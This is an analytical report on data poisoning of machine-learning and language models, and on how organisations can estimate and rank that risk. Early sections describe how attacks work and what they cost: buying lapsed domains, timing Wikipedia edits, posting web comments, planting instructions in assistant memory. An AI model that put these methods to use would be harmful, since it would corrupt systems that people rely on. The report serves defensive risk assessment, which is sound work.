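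Kaneko proves a related limit on what poisoning can achieve. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor, and teaches it to the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure must have learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model this way.

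Experiments with two kinds of secret rule are consistent with the argument. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was large, and the hard rule depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86–94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

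Kaneko's theorem does not guarantee that a defender will find a backdoor. It covers only backdoors taught through labels, so it excludes an attacker who also designs the training inputs around a secret key. More importantly, it assumes that the defender has correctly labelled, representative examples of triggered inputs. A hospital that doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such examples, and may get its first only after the attacker has used the trigger on a patient.

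## How likely is poisoning in practice, and how well can that be known?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often poisoning happens. Researchers can estimate what an attack would cost and how many bad records would get through, and companies have reported some attempts. But few organisations look for poisoning, and a successful attack may go unnoticed.

### Routes into the training data

The main routes differ in who can use them and what they cost:

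| Route | Who could use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Anyone who can post a comment, edit a wiki or buy a lapsed web address | From about $60 a year |
| User feedback | Anyone with enough accounts, real or fake | Accounts and automation |
| Shared threat reports | Anyone who can upload a file | Making many variants of a file |
| Sensors | The device's owner, or someone who breaks into it or its network | Physical or network access |
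| Contractors | Workers who label or enter records | Little beyond doing the job badly |
| Purchased datasets | The supplier, its staff or someone who breaks into its systems | High for an outsider, but one success reaches every customer |
| Insiders | Staff who create or handle records | Little money, but a risk of dismissal or prosecution |

People who already handle the data need the least money to poison it. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) write that radiology technicians, records staff and research coordinators could all insert bad records during routine work, without access to the model or its code. They also describe a campaign in which outsiders would pose as patients at clinics and recite scripted symptoms for an AI note-taker to record. They estimate that this would cost $50,000 to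 $200,000, but they know of no precedent and have low confidence in the scenario. In another scenario, someone poisons a vendor's medical model and affects 50 to 200 institutions at once. All of these scenarios are projections, not documented incidents.

### The cost of altering web datasets

The best-known cost estimate comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in a collection for under $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, that is about 40,000. In a private simulation, changing only 1,000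 of them made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains, served an error message instead of images, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. In one older collection, a single domain fitted the pattern, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 4 million domains hosted at least one changed image. They checked a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious, but did not examine the rest.

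Their second attack used Wikipedia, which publishes copies of all its articles twice a month. A program copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a false edit shortly before it reaches a given article. The copy keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, although bans and limits on editing would reduce the figure in practice.

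Some of these weaknesses now have a partial remedy. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six collections published hashes of their images so that users can check whether an image has changed since it was indexed. Three collections released later did not include hashes. A strict check would also discard much of the data. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. The other 1.8 million would be discarded, including those that a website had only resized.

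Newer work has found a route that needs neither lapsed domains nor careful timing. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments posted under web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the pages in a large web crawl had comments.
- 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived when software extracted the page's text.
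- 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text.

The product is about 0.13%. An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the final data. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who targeted only pages with comments would need to post about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments on saved copies of pages instead of posting them, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators who delete spam or sites that require an account.

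The figure of 250 comes from the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but the comparison makes the attack look easier than it is. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain fewer than 10,000 words, far less text than the 250 documents in those experiments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed the kind of poison that makes a model produce nonsense, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. Advertisements did not work as a way to insert poison, because their main content does not appear in the extracted text.

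An attacker who gets text into the training data also needs its effect to survive later training. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave them ordinary training as assistants. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

### Attempts and confirmed harm

News reports often use "poisoning" for three different things, only the first of which is training-data poisoning. Poisoned training data changes the model itself. The second is a failure of live retrieval, in which a chatbot that searches the web while it answers can repeat a false page without any change to the model. The third affects stored memory, because some assistants keep notes between conversations and an attacker can plant a false one.

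The clearest attempts to poison training data have targeted spam filters. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let such mail through. Bursztein does not report that this damaged the filter. Nelson and colleagues did ruin a spam filter, SpamBayes, but they did so in a laboratory rather than on a live system.

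One case of possible poisoning through threat reports involved VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and shares them with security companies. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, someone had used a program to produce many variants of one piece of ransomware. The service classed them as the same family, although some could not run. The case confirms that manipulated files entered a collection that companies may use to train their detectors, but it does not establish that any detector became worse.

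The best evidence that contractors have harmed models is a single survey answer. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning, two of whom described poisoning. One wrote only of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other reported that a partner company's employees, who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, "harming the models". Because the survey was anonymous, nobody outside the company can check this account.

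Public harm is easier to confirm for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages after hostile users talked to it. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) treats the incident as data poisoning, although a chatbot can also repeat users' words without learning from them.

Poison Fountain, an open attempt to damage future models, began in January 2026. It gives website owners links to a nearly endless supply of faulty computer code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its members state on its website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and an anonymous source said that they work for large US AI companies. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) notes that it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether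 developers could simply filter the code out. So far the project is evidence only of an intention to poison training data. The same is true of the wider protest movement that TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described in August 2026.

Reddit users in that movement did cause one visible error. In August, AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) described a group with 46,000 followers and a coordinated set of posts claiming that President Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. The AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the claim for a time. AdNews wrote that the language model had "absorbed" it, but live retrieval is a much better explanation. Benchmark.pl's *AI dało się nabrać. Fake z Reddita "uśmiercił" Trumpa* (2026) had covered the error by July 6, less than a month after the supposed death, which leaves little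 time to train and release a new model. The false answer is confirmed, and DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected it, but damage to a model's training remains unconfirmed.

Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* is an even clearer example of the confusion. It quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false web page about a talent for eating hot dogs. Chatbots were repeating the story within 24 hours. That is far too fast for training, so despite the post's title, they must have found the page by searching. Companies use the same weakness to sell products. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that sellers of peptides had flooded a Reddit forum on health experiments with promotional posts. The immediate target was again AI search, though the posts could also end up in later training data.

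Microsoft (2026) discovered a trend of companies targeting the stored memory of AI assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers found about 50 different hidden instructions from 31 companies, mostly behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The attempts are well documented, but their success varied between assistants and over time. O'Flaherty (2026) explains in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that a planted memory can affect answers weeks later, whereas an instruction hidden in a single conversation usually stops working when the conversation ends. Deleting the planted memory removes the problem, but it would not fix a poisoned model.

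### What a clean record proves

There are few confirmed cases of poisoning. Carlini (2023), in a talk also called *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning but "almost no 'real' attacks". The small number of known cases is not enough to show that poisoning is too rare to worry about, even for an organisation that has never had a case itself.

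Suppose a group of hospitals has 20 model-years of experience, for example 20 models in use for a year each, and has found no poisoning. If every model has the same chance p of being poisoned in a year, independently of the others, the chance of no events in 20 model-years is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 13.9%

So even if about 14% of models were poisoned every year, one group in 20 would still have a clean record. The 14% limit is the highest rate that the record can't comfortably rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. The record is little help in estimating how much lower, because a clean record would be 82% likely if the true rate were 1% a year and 98% likely if it were 0.1%.

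This calculation assumes that the hospitals would notice every event. If they would notice only a share d, the equation for T model-years becomes (1 − dp)ᵀ = 0.05, and for long records the upper limit on p is close to 3/(dT). If they would notice a fifth of events and have noticed none in 200 model-years, the limit is about 3/(0.2 × 200), or 7.5% a year (7.4% from the exact equation). That is about half the limit for 20 model-years when every event would be noticed, although the record is ten times as long.

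| Model-years without a known event | Upper limit if all events are noticed | If a fifth are noticed | If one in 20 is noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 70% | no limit |
| 200 | 1.5% | 7.4% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |

No one knows which column fits a typical organisation, but there are reasons to doubt the first. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews with 28 organisations, in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would often need 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, and sometimes years. They base this estimate on other studies, since nobody has measured the delay directly. If it is roughly right, 20 models that have each been in service for a few months provide very little evidence yet.

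The models may not be independent either. If all 20 learn from one supplier's data, they will probably all be clean or all be poisoned, so their record is closer to one observation than to 20.

Incident counts can also be too high, because accidents sometimes look like attacks. One person in the survey by Grosse and colleagues described a malware detector that got worse after one family of malware dominated its training data. The cause was a badly configured filter. In other answers, the researchers could not tell whether there had been an attacker. The two poisoning reports among 139 people also can't be converted into a yearly rate, because the participants were not a random sample and worked with different numbers of models for different lengths of time.

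### What a passed test changes

A test result should change an estimate by an amount that depends on how often the test is wrong. Suppose a hospital believes that there is a 1% chance its model is poisoned. It runs a test that catches 60% of poisoned models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 such models, 100 would be poisoned and 40 of those would pass. Of the 9,900 clean models, 9,405 would pass. The chance that a model is poisoned after it passes is therefore

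40/(40 + 9,405) = 0.42%

The pass lowers the estimated risk by more than half but doesn't come close to eliminating it. A failure would raise the estimate to 60/(60 + 495), or 10.8%, so the model would still probably be clean.

For low risks, a pass multiplies the starting estimate by about 0.4/0.95, or 0.42. The hospital would end at 0.04% if it started from 0.1%, and at 4.5% if it started from 10%. The final figure is therefore only as accurate as the starting estimate, and a clean record of 20 model-years can't show whether 0.1% or 10% is the better starting estimate.

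Passing a second test would reduce the risk from 0.42% to 0.18%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. The same condition applies to paired detectors.

The type of attack matters even more. An ordinary accuracy test is no more likely to fail a model with a well-hidden backdoor than a clean model. Suppose half of the 1% risk comes from backdoors and half from attacks that make predictions worse in general, and that the test catches 60% of the general attacks. After a pass, the total risk falls to 0.71%, but the chance of a backdoor is still 0.5%, which is about 70% of the remaining risk.

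Detection rates like this 60% usually come from experiments with known attacks. An attacker who can run the test in advance will keep changing the poison until it passes. If the test detects only 20% of such attacks, a pass lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.84%. Such an attacker is plausible for language models, since developers publish some of their filters and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker will test the poison against them first.

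### The attacker's choice of target

Estimates of equipment failure can lean on past records because a pump doesn't decide when to break. An attacker compares targets. Someone motivated by money will go ahead if

chance of success × gain > cost, including the risk of punishment

Suppose a medical supplier could gain $500,000 by biasing a model that a hospital uses to choose its purchases. If the attack costs $100,000 and has a 30% chance of success, the expected gain is $150,000 and the attack is worth trying. If better checks halve the chance of success, the expected gain falls to $75,000 and the supplier gives up. The hospital's risk from that supplier falls to zero, even though the checks would stop only some attempts. But if the hospital later uses the model for purchases twice as large, the expected gain returns to $150,000 and the attack is worth trying again, even though the data and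 the checks haven't changed.

Real attackers don't know these numbers precisely, but they respond to profit. Bursztein reported that when the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, Google saw a surge of people trying to steal its computing power to mine the currency. Attempts also increase when attacks become easier. Microsoft traced many of the attempts to poison assistants' memories to free software that adds the necessary buttons to a website. Once such a tool exists, the likelihood of attack rises for many organisations at once, so the absence of recorded attacks before its release is weak evidence that they are safe now.

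Strong defences at one hospital may also send the attacker to another, which lowers the first hospital's risk but not the total risk. Some attackers don't want money. The supporters of Poison Fountain want to damage AI in general, and the contractors who spoiled their labels feared for their jobs. Such attackers may prefer to target the most prominent model or the one that threatens to replace them.

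In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, about half of the participants thought an attack on their AI systems within a year was unlikely or very unlikely. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that nobody outside the organisation could reach the data, but this does not rule out poisoning by staff or contractors. Others doubted that anyone would have a motive.

An organisation can measure part of its risk by planting harmless test records through each route and counting how many reach the training set. It can't measure how many people will try to poison the data, so it has to judge that from who has access and what they could gain. The estimate used to score the risk should be a range for each route, with a date and the defences it assumes. If a hospital starts retraining its dosing model on figures sent in by patients, it opens a new route, and earlier years without a known attack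 provide no evidence about that route.

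## Why does likelihood times impact misrank rare, severe poisoning?

Many organisations list the risks they have identified in a risk register and rank them by multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score. *MCP-in-SoS*, a 2026 method for rating weaknesses in programs that connect AI models to outside tools, still treats this as the standard formula. Poisoning tends to rank low under it, partly because the scores are crude and partly because an average is a poor measure of a loss the organisation could not survive.

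### The five-by-five matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The most common size is five by five, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, which summarises research by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel on the oil and gas industry. Users generally colour the cells green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to monitor and red for unacceptable ones.

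Suppose a company that supplies warfarin-dosing models to hospitals uses these scales:

| Score | Likelihood in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1% | below $100,000 |
| 2 | 1–10% | $100,000–$500,000 |
| 3 | 10–50% | $500,000–$2 million |
| 4 | 50–90% | $2 million–$10 million |
| 5 | above 90% | above $10 million |

The company estimates a 0.5% chance each year that poisoning will cost it $40 million, which scores 1 × 5 = 5. It also estimates an 80% chance each year of an outage that will cost $250,000, which scores 4 × 2 = 8. The outage ranks higher, although both risks have the same exposure (likelihood multiplied by loss) of $200,000 a year. If the chance of poisoning rose to 0.9%, its exposure would rise to $360,000, but its score would still be 5.

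The ranking also depends on where the company divides its scales into bands. If the lowest likelihood band ended at 0.2% instead of 1%, poisoning would score 2 × 5 = 10 and rank first. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, part of the UK's National Risk Register, sets the likelihood boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, which would give both risks a score of 10.

Even with fixed bands, the result depends on how the company combines the scores. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) lists several formulas, including a simple average, and notes that they lead to different priorities. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that weights likelihood at 0.4 and impact at 0.6. Wall describes the result as a product, but the printed scores are weighted sums. Some companies also number their scales in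 reverse, so that 1 is the worst score. JPT reports that five of the 30 papers in the oil and gas study did this.

| Rule | Poisoning | Outage | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores | 5 | 8 | Outage |
| Average of the scores | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 0.4 × likelihood + 0.6 × impact | 3.4 | 2.8 | Poisoning |
| Product, with 1 as the worst score | 5 | 8 | Poisoning (lower is worse) |
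| Exposure | $200,000 | $200,000 | Tie |

The likelihood and impact scores are ordinal, which means they show only the order of the categories. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that multiplication has no defined meaning on such a scale. A score of 4 need not represent twice as much as a score of 2.

Many matrices use bands that grow by a roughly constant factor. If each step on either scale is a fivefold increase, moving one step down in likelihood and one step up in impact leaves the exposure unchanged. The (likelihood, impact) scores (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) then represent the same exposure and all sum to 6, but their products are 5, 8 and 9. For a given sum, the product is largest when the two scores are equal, so multiplying ranks middling risks above rare, severe ones and frequent, trivial ones with the same exposure.

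Engineers have met the same problem in failure mode and effects analysis, which multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which used the method for proton therapy, warns that the product can give too much weight to intermediate ratings, particularly when severity is high and occurrence is low. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, gives an example with two imaginary biological weapons rated from 1 to 6 on three factors. One is rated 3, 3 and 6 (medium, medium and high), and the other is rated 4, 4 and 4 (all medium). The verbal ratings make the first weapon look worse, but its product is 54, compared with 64 for the second.

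### Cox's results

Risk analyst Tony Cox's 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the best-known critique of risk matrices, compares the colours in a matrix with the exact product of likelihood and impact. Each cell covers a range of products, and the ranges of neighbouring cells overlap, so the smaller of two risks can get the worse rating. On the company's scales, a 12% chance of losing $600,000 scores 9 and an 85% chance of losing $450,000 scores 8, although the first exposure is $72,000 and the second is about $380,000.

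Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small leak would be rated a medium risk because its severity is negligible, while the large one would be rated high. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

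Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains which colourings avoid the worst errors. Cox's minimum requirement, weak consistency, is that every red risk has a larger product of likelihood and impact than every green one. This rules out red cells in the bottom row, where likelihood is lowest. Suppose the company coloured its bottom-right cell red. That cell includes a one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 million, which has a product of $20. The green cell at the bottom left includes a 0.9% chance of losing $90,000, which has a product of $810, so a green risk would have a larger product than a red one.

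Cox adds two more requirements. A small increase in likelihood and impact should not move a risk straight from green to red. Cells that contain the same levels of risk should also share a colour, at least at the red and green extremes. Together, the three requirements make every cell in the bottom row and the left column green and rule out red in the next row and column. A matrix that meets them must give a 0.5% chance of losing $40 million the same colour as a 0.5% chance of losing $50. The UK government does not follow that logic in its planning. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a national power outage, a low-likelihood but catastrophic risk, among the areas that need additional focus.

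A matrix can do worse than chance when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate Cox's example, which uses a two-by-two matrix and the rule

frequency = z − severity

Let z be 0.75 and divide both scales at 0.5. Risks that are low on both scales get a low rating, and risks that are high on one scale get a medium rating. Some points on the line are:

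| Severity | Frequency | Product | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every medium risk on this line has a smaller product than every low one, so the matrix always ranks such a pair wrongly, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Here the matrix overrates rare, severe risks relative to their exposure, whereas the product of 1-to-5 scores tends to underrate them. Cox's results therefore show that matrices are unreliable, but not that they always err in the same direction.

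Frequency and severity are often negatively correlated, as in this example. Rozell notes that this is typical of terrorism assessments, and Vatanpour and colleagues explain that safety work has made the most serious hazards rarer. They tested how much the correlation matters in practice using twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread, for which it was −0.81. Their matrix ordered the low and medium risks correctly, and they could reproduce Cox's reversal only by generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. But the low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, from 0.003 to 3. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had a limited effect on these data.

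### Equal exposure, unequal danger

More precise figures would remove the errors that come from coarse cells. The company could calculate the exposures directly and find that poisoning and the outage both cost $200,000 a year on average. But if it has reserves of $10 million, only poisoning can ruin it. Different measures of loss answer different questions:

| Measure | Poisoning | Outage | Question |
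|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $200,000 | What is the average yearly cost over the long run? |
| 99th-percentile loss | $0 | $250,000 | What loss will the company exceed in at most one year in 100? |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $20 million | $250,000 | How bad are the worst years on average? |
| Chance of losing more than $10 million | 0.5% | 0% | How likely is ruin? |

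The 99th-percentile loss, which banks call value at risk, is zero for poisoning because 99.5% of years pass without it. If the chance of poisoning rose from 0.5% to 1.1%, the expected loss would rise to $440,000, but the 99th-percentile loss would jump from zero to $40 million. A company that relies on value at risk alone could report no risk until its estimate of the chance of poisoning exceeds 1%.

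The average loss over the worst 1% of years, called expected shortfall, does include the poisoning loss. Poisoning happens in half of those years, so the average is $20 million. But a year with poisoning loses $40 million, so reserves of $20 million would still be too small. Krisper recommends a loss exceedance curve, which plots the chance of losing more than each possible amount. For these two risks combined, assuming they are independent, the chance of losing more than $100,000 is 80.1%, and the chance is 0.5% for any amount from $250,000 up to just below $40 million.

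Expected loss works well for someone who can spread the risk. An insurer that covers 10,000 such companies, with independent risks, would expect 50 claims a year, give or take about seven, so the average would be a good guide to its costs. The company has only one set of reserves, and its chance of at least one poisoning over 20 years is 9.5%. After a ruinous year, it can't wait for good years to bring its average loss down to $200,000.

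When a loss ruins the company, the company's own accounts can also omit part of it. The company can't pay out more than the $10 million it has, so its owners' expected loss is only $50,000 a year. Patients, hospitals and other creditors bear the remaining $150,000. A register that includes only the company's losses would therefore rank poisoning well below the outage.

### What is different about poisoning

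The 0.5% figure is a guess, and as the previous section explained, a clean record can't narrow it much. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, the exposure ranges from $20,000 to $2 million. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* converts the likelihood of malicious acts into a percentage and scores it on the same scale as accidents, which allows comparison but leaves only one number for each risk. Wall cites research in which people treated probabilities of up to about 5% as if they were zero, and this whole range falls within that limit.

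The loss depends on how long the poison goes unnoticed. If a poisoned model costs $3.3 million a month, the company loses $40 million when it takes a year to find the problem, but only $6.7 million, which it would survive, when it takes two months. Krisper objects to including detection in a risk score because being able to detect a hazard does not make it less severe. That objection is weaker for poisoning, because the harm grows with each wrong prediction, so early detection reduces the total.

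A poisoned model can also make many wrong decisions at once. Suppose a company is liable for dosing errors among 10,000 patients, each of whom has a one-in-20,000 chance per year of an error that costs $400,000. If the errors are independent, the company expects 0.5 errors a year and will practically never see more than 25, the number that would use up its reserves. Now suppose the errors come from poisoning, which has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and harms 100 of the patients if it does. The expected number of errors and each patient's risk are unchanged, but the company now has a 0.5% chance of having to pay for 100 errors in one year.

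A shared data source creates a similar problem across models. Suppose the company has five models, and poisoning any one of them would cost $8 million. Each has a 0.5% chance of being poisoned in a year:

| | Models poisoned independently | All models share one source |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of losing more than $10 million | 0.025% | 0.5% |
| Largest possible loss | $40 million | $40 million |

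If the models fail independently, ruin requires at least two to fail in the same year. If they all learn from the same corrupted records, they fail together, and ruin is about 20 times as likely. A register that lists the models separately would give each a score of 1 × 4 = 4 in both cases. Adding those scores would not give the combined risk, a limitation Vatanpour and colleagues quote from an international standard on risk assessment.

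Actuaries can model such links. *The Common Shock Model for Correlated Insurance Losses* (Meyers, 2007) multiplies two independent losses by the same random factor, β. If each original loss and β have standard deviations equal to 10% of their averages, the correlation between the resulting losses is about 0.5. Greater variation in β increases the correlation.

Shared weaknesses also affect the choice of controls. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list can miss the best combination of controls when their benefits are correlated. Suppose three checks stop 60%, 55% and 40% of poisoning attempts, and the company can afford two. Working down the list, it would choose the first two. But if the 55% check stops only attempts that the 60% check also stops, the pair stops 60%. The 60% and 40% checks together would stop 76% if they work independently.

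### Can expected value account for ruin?

Defenders of expected value reply that these examples count money when they should count how much each outcome matters. Decision theorists use a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome, and recommend the action with the highest expected utility. Wall argues that matrices leave out the decision maker's preferences. If the company considers closure as bad as losing $200 million, a 0.5% chance of closure counts as $1 million a year, five times as much as the outage. This is still an expected-value calculation, but it no longer treats the two risks as equal.

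The result depends on the utility function, and some functions make poisoning look less important. Wall recommends one based on the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's studies of how people choose. It gives a loss of size x a negative value proportional to x raised to a power, typically between 0.5 and 0.8. With a power of 0.7, losing $40 million to poisoning is only about 35 times as bad as losing $250,000 to an outage, although the loss is 160 times as large. Because the outage is 160 times as likely, poisoning counts for only about a fifth as much as the outage. Expected utility therefore represents an aversion to ruin only if someone decides how bad ruin would be and builds that into the function.

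### The case for better matrices

Some practitioners think the critics have tested badly designed matrices. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, calls multiplying the scores an easily fixed mistake and notes that few organisations use Cox's two-by-two grid. Talbot also quotes Cox's finding that typical matrices can clearly compare only a small share of random pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Talbot replies that a good register contains 20 or 30 significant risks, not hundreds, and that in the standard process managers decide how to spend money after they have looked at each risk in detail. The article also promotes risk-assessment software, but its point about spending decisions is fair.

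That later stage helps only if the risk reaches it. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool that can show which issues need no further consideration for now. A rare, severe risk rated green could therefore be screened out before the later stage.

Better-defined severity categories remove some ranking errors. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, consider a weather service that warns when the chance of a given level of rainfall reaches 10%. If it scores moderate, severe and extreme rain separately, a 9% chance of each triggers no warning, but an 11% chance of moderate rain alone triggers one. They recommend overlapping categories, so that "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme rain. The first forecast then gives a 27% chance of moderate or worse rain, which triggers a warning. The same change would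 help a company whose poisoning losses could fall into several bands, depending on when it finds the problem.

Their design only partly solves the problem of rare, severe risks, because it still gives every cell in the bottom row the lowest warning level. A 9% chance of extreme rain, with no chance of anything milder, would produce no warning. The company would have to set its lowest likelihood band so low that it could safely ignore even a catastrophe there.

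Better labels also help. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people. In the second, each step on the scales represented a fivefold increase. Participants who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.39 out of 18 on questions comparing flood risks, against 7.61 for those who saw the labels 1 to 5. Multiplying the larger labels would also correct the bias towards middling risks, since a risk at steps 1 and 5 would score 625, the same as a risk at steps 4 and 2. But even with the better labels, participants got only 58% of the questions right, and the experiments did not test whether matrices lead to better decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published evidence that they do and found none.

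Vatanpour and colleagues still advise against abandoning matrices, which can start a useful discussion as long as nobody treats the colours as the decision. Rozell prefers a simple calculation with actual numbers, combined with expert judgement. The calculation has a clear advantage for poisoning, because the company can work out whether a loss would exceed its reserves even when it has little idea how likely the loss is.

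### The cost of worrying about everything

If severe risks get special treatment, an organisation could spend without limit on remote scenarios. Sutherland and colleagues cite an earlier critic, Woodruff, who thought institutions already focused too much on impact and too little on likelihood. Anyone can imagine a disaster that would close the company, and a rule that always ranked ruinous risks first would put a one-in-a-billion disaster ahead of the outage that happens in four years out of five. Spending $200,000 on protection against each of 50 such disasters would itself use up the company's entire $10 million.

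Putting a finite value on ruin limits how much the company should spend to prevent it. If closure is as bad as losing $200 million, eliminating a 0.5% yearly chance of it is worth at most $1 million a year, halving that chance is worth at most $500,000, and eliminating a one-in-a-million chance is worth only $200. But the limit is no more precise than the estimated likelihood. Across the range from 0.05% to 5%, the limit for eliminating the risk runs from $100,000 to $10 million a year, so the company has good reason to start with controls that would be worth their cost even at the low end.

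## How does a risk register record and treat rare, severe poisoning?

A company whose risk register contains only scores will probably rank poisoning too low. A fuller register also records why each risk has its priority, what the company will do about it, and who has accepted the remaining risk. NIST describes such a register in a series of reports on cybersecurity risk that it updated in 2025.

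### Exposure and priority

The series' main report is by Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*. Its template gives each risk one row, with fields for:

- an identifier, a priority, a description and a category
- the current likelihood, impact and exposure, before any new response
- the type, cost and description of the response
- an owner and a status

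Assumptions, schedules and the names of decision makers go in a longer document, the risk detail record, which the row links to.

Exposure and priority have separate fields because they can differ. One step in the main report ranks risks by exposure, but business context and stakeholders' priorities may also affect the order. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) write more explicitly in *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* that the highest priorities "may not always be those with the greatest exposure value". They note that many organisations sort the register by exposure first and then move individual risks up or down. For example, a communications outage might move up if it would break a promise to customers.

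For the company that supplies warfarin-dosing models, poisoning and the outage have equal exposure. The company can rank poisoning first because one poisoning event would cost $40 million, four times its reserves. It should record that reason so that a later reviewer doesn't mistake the ranking for an error and change it.

Some invented entries in the prioritisation report show that exposure doesn't settle the response either:

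| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Exposure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a computer from reception | 75% | $2,000 | $1,500 | Accept |
| Tampering with factory control systems | 37% | $1 million | $370,000 | Avoid |
| Ransomware in the financial reporting system | 90% | $3.25–4 million | $2.9–3.6 million | Mitigate |

The ransomware has eight to ten times the exposure of the tampering. But the chief executive will accept no risk to customers' trust, so the tampering gets the more drastic response, a ban on connecting the factory's systems to any other network.

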